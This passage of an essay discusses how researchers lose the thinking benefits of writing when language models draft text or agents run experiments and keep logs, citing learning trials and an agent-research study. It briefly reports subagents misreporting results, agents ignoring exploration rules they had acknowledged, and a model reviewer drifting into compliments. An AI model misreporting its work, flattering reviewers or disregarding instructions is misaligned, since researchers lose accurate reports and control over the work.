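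A paper's final draft may fail all these tests and still be worth a week's work, because by then the researcher is writing for readers and should judge the draft by whether they understand it. One unproductive draft on an unsettled question isn't alarming. But if three drafts in a row have changed only the wording, and she could run the first experiment tonight, she should stop writing and run it.

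## When a language model writes the log or the draft

A researcher can now have a language model do her writing while she runs another experiment. She can also have agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, run the experiment and write the log. This may be a sensible use of her time if the text is for other people. But if she was writing to find out what she thought, her idea could still be as vague as when she started, even if the draft is polished.

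Writing is supposed to help a researcher think because it makes her choose between vague words, put her reasons in order and answer an imagined sceptic. She still does some of this if she dictates her thoughts and a model arranges them. She does less if she edits a draft that a model wrote from her results, and perhaps none if she only reads what agents report.

### Dictating thoughts for a model to arrange

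Nanda dictated much of *How I Think About My Research Process*. He gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of his old blog posts, and he credits the model as his co-author. In the same post, he says that writing things up forces you to clarify your understanding.

His two views are consistent because he had written about research before, so in this post he mainly needed to organize ideas he already had. Someone dictating a memo about last night's results still has to work out what they think of them.

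She would still do some of it by talking, as Chi and colleagues' students did when they explained a textbook aloud. But a speaker can give her reasons in any order and leave a model to connect them. Suppose the researcher studying refusals says, "Refusals went up, and the model I'm studying often mentions tests. I guess that's why." A model writing this up might turn it into "The model refuses more because it recognises the test." This would remove her hesitation, which was the best clue that she needed a control.

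The software developer Simon Willison (2025) makes sure to give a model far more text than it returns. He hardly ever publishes prose that a model wrote, and feels least uneasy about notes that a model made from a long voice conversation with him. He recommends keeping the input much longer than the output as a way to feel less like a cheat, and doesn't claim that it helps him think. A model that condenses an hour of talk is probably less likely to invent claims than one that expands three bullet points, but either can easily add a causal link that the writer didn't state.

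### Trials with students and engineers

None of the main trials of writing or learning with AI tested dictation, and the most publicized one was small. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 a search engine and 18 no tools. The researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

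Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the people who had used no tools switched to ChatGPT. Those who had started without tools remembered more of what they wrote. This might be a reason to draft before using a model, but the sample was small.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual standard of 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100. They also found that the preprint's two reports of the fourth session's quoting results contradict each other. The low sense of ownership may have been accurate, since ChatGPT had written some of the text.

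Their most relevant criticism is that people can quote a sentence without understanding it. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their essays' arguments, which is much closer to what a researcher needs to know, but reported no results from those questions. Kosmyna said it was too early to draw conclusions from such a small sample, according to Dawn's *‘Writing is thinking’*.

Later trials were larger, and their results conflict. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The ChatGPT group did worse on a test 45 days later.

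Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They were allowed to use AI in only half of the computer labs. Those with access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. The first test had five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question.

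The students with access to AI learned more, and they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. This is some evidence against the idea that people learn by doing the writing themselves. But the students were learning published facts, which a chatbot can explain, and a chatbot can't look up what a researcher's new result means.

How students used the AI also seemed to matter. Contractor and Reyes classified about half of the users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group kept its gains on the knowledge test and tended to write better essays a week later without help. The second group's essays improved only while the students had AI. But the students chose how to use it, so those who had it do the work may have been less interested from the start.

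*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial, in which 52 professional engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later test of comprehension and debugging, and weren't significantly more productive. Engineers learning a library are more like alignment researchers than undergraduates reading about carbon capture are, but they too were learning something other people already understood.

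### Editing what a model wrote

Suppose the refusal researcher gives a model her tables and asks for a results section. It writes, "Refusals reach 93% when the model recognises the evaluation, which explains the overall increase." The number is right, but she has no control to support the explanation. In her own outline, she noticed an empty cell where the control should have been. The model's paragraph sounds complete, so she has to notice the missing control without that cue.

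People seem to change text less when a model wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which people with relevant expertise edited scientific abstracts for an imaginary conference. When the abstracts had no authorship labels, participants made fewer edits to the AI-generated ones, often because they found them more readable. The AI abstracts may have needed fewer changes, but readability is a poor guide to whether a claim follows from the evidence.

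Reading a ready-made synthesis may also affect what people can write later. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, people who had learned about a topic from a chatbot wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts than people who had used Google. The difference persisted when both groups had seen the same facts. The Google users had to put those facts together themselves, which may be why their advice was longer and more specific.

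Staff at Anthropic describe a similar problem with code. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025). Respondents reported, on average, using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive with it. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because it takes effort to understand code they didn't write.

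They mostly kept high-level thinking and design for themselves and gave Claude work that was easy to check. Some worried about losing the skills to write code and criticise Claude's. One said that when producing output is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would recognise as a problem.

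People also now go to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. Some staff said this gave them fewer chances to mentor or collaborate, even at a company where people share half-formed thoughts in open notebooks. A junior researcher may get a faster answer from Claude, but nobody more senior learns that she was confused.

In this study, Anthropic looked at its own staff using its own product, with models that are now more than a year old. The study relied on staff members' own accounts of their understanding, without testing it. Their complaints are still worth taking seriously, because Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish them.

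### Reading the record that agents keep

Agents that run experiments usually keep a more complete log than a person would, because they can record every command and result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also do good research. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed. The agents could keep research logs, and they wrote their own papers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

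The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents had written a lot about their research without rethinking it. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests. The personas agent planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours and settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

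Criticism didn't help much either. In about 15 rounds of review, a separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws the human experts later found. For example, it noticed that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the personas paper, the reviewer objected to "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

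A human writer who imagines a sceptic may realise that she needs another experiment. The agent had an actual critic, but mostly responded by writing more defensive prose. Its human reviewer found the writing so heavily hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done or found.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results in the final papers, so dishonesty wasn't the main problem. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check. A supervisor could therefore have read an accurate log every day and still received a paper that didn't answer her question.

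Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software set-up and saw much the same failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They released most of the logs and reviews, so other people can check their interpretation.

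They also cite an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI gave several leading models a scratchpad for lessons from a complex board game. The models didn't improve even after 30 games, so at least in that case, keeping notes didn't help them learn. A person who hadn't read the notes wouldn't have learned from them either.

This problem can also affect a whole team. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the researcher Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a software team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. A laboratory could accumulate cognitive debt even with a perfect archive of its experiments, if no employee could explain them.

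### What a model can add

Using a model is much easier to justify when the researcher writes the draft first and the model then reviews it. In *AI use*, Thomas (2026) says that ChatGPT carefully checks the material he links to in his blog posts on machine learning. It once followed a link in his draft to training code and found a bug he had missed. The bug hadn't changed his result, but it could have affected later runs. Few colleagues would check a link that carefully. He stopped using Gemini as a reviewer when its feedback became mostly compliments, which are worse than no review if the writer believes them.

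*Prober.ai* (2026) presents a tool that gives feedback on argumentative writing as questions and does not write or rewrite any text. The student has to answer the questions herself, as she would a sceptical colleague's. OpenAI's *What students gain from ChatGPT critical thinking training* describes a randomized study in which students who had both ChatGPT and a critical-thinking exercise improved on more measures than those who had only one. Their work was more coherent, and they questioned assumptions more. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

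Models can also write records that nobody else would. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, including tedious but useful documentation. Some of Vinitsky's students struggle to keep a notebook at all. A log written by an agent is better than no log, because the researcher can at least look up which settings she used.

A researcher whose agent writes the log should probably still write some of it herself. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) cites a trial in which high school students took notes on a text, with or without a chatbot, or only asked the chatbot about it. Three days later, both groups of note-takers did better on a comprehension test than the students who had only used the chatbot. The researcher could similarly leave the set-up and results to the agent but write the expectation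 and interpretation herself, especially since she can't recover those from the files.

### Instructions and reports

If agents do the rest of the work, the researcher has to think about what to ask for and how to judge the results. Suppose she tells an agent to find out whether a model knows it is being tested. She might notice how vague "knows" is only when she tries to write the claim down herself. If the agent picks one meaning, runs thousands of prompts overnight and returns a clear answer, she may never notice that it made a choice.

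To avoid this, she has to decide beforehand what she means, which control to use and what result would make her drop the claim. She did this work in her fourth draft, so she still has to write that draft, but now as instructions. Even good instructions may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents rules for how long to explore, which the agents acknowledged early on and later ignored.

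Careful instructions can save a researcher time even when she can easily run another experiment, because she still has to read the reports. Suppose an agent turns one instruction into ten reports that each take her an hour to judge, and that an hour of drafting would catch half of the flaws that make an instruction useless. If the instruction would otherwise be useless, that hour saves her five hours of reading on average, so drafting saves time overall when the chance of a useless instruction is more than 20%.

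Judging reports may be the harder job. The researchers who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, and could see that hand-picked data was a much bigger problem than a misplaced detail. A researcher who has only read reports wouldn't have that experience. She can still follow Nanda's advice to learn from her own predictions by writing down what she expects before she opens an agent's report. She can also run some of the experiments herself.
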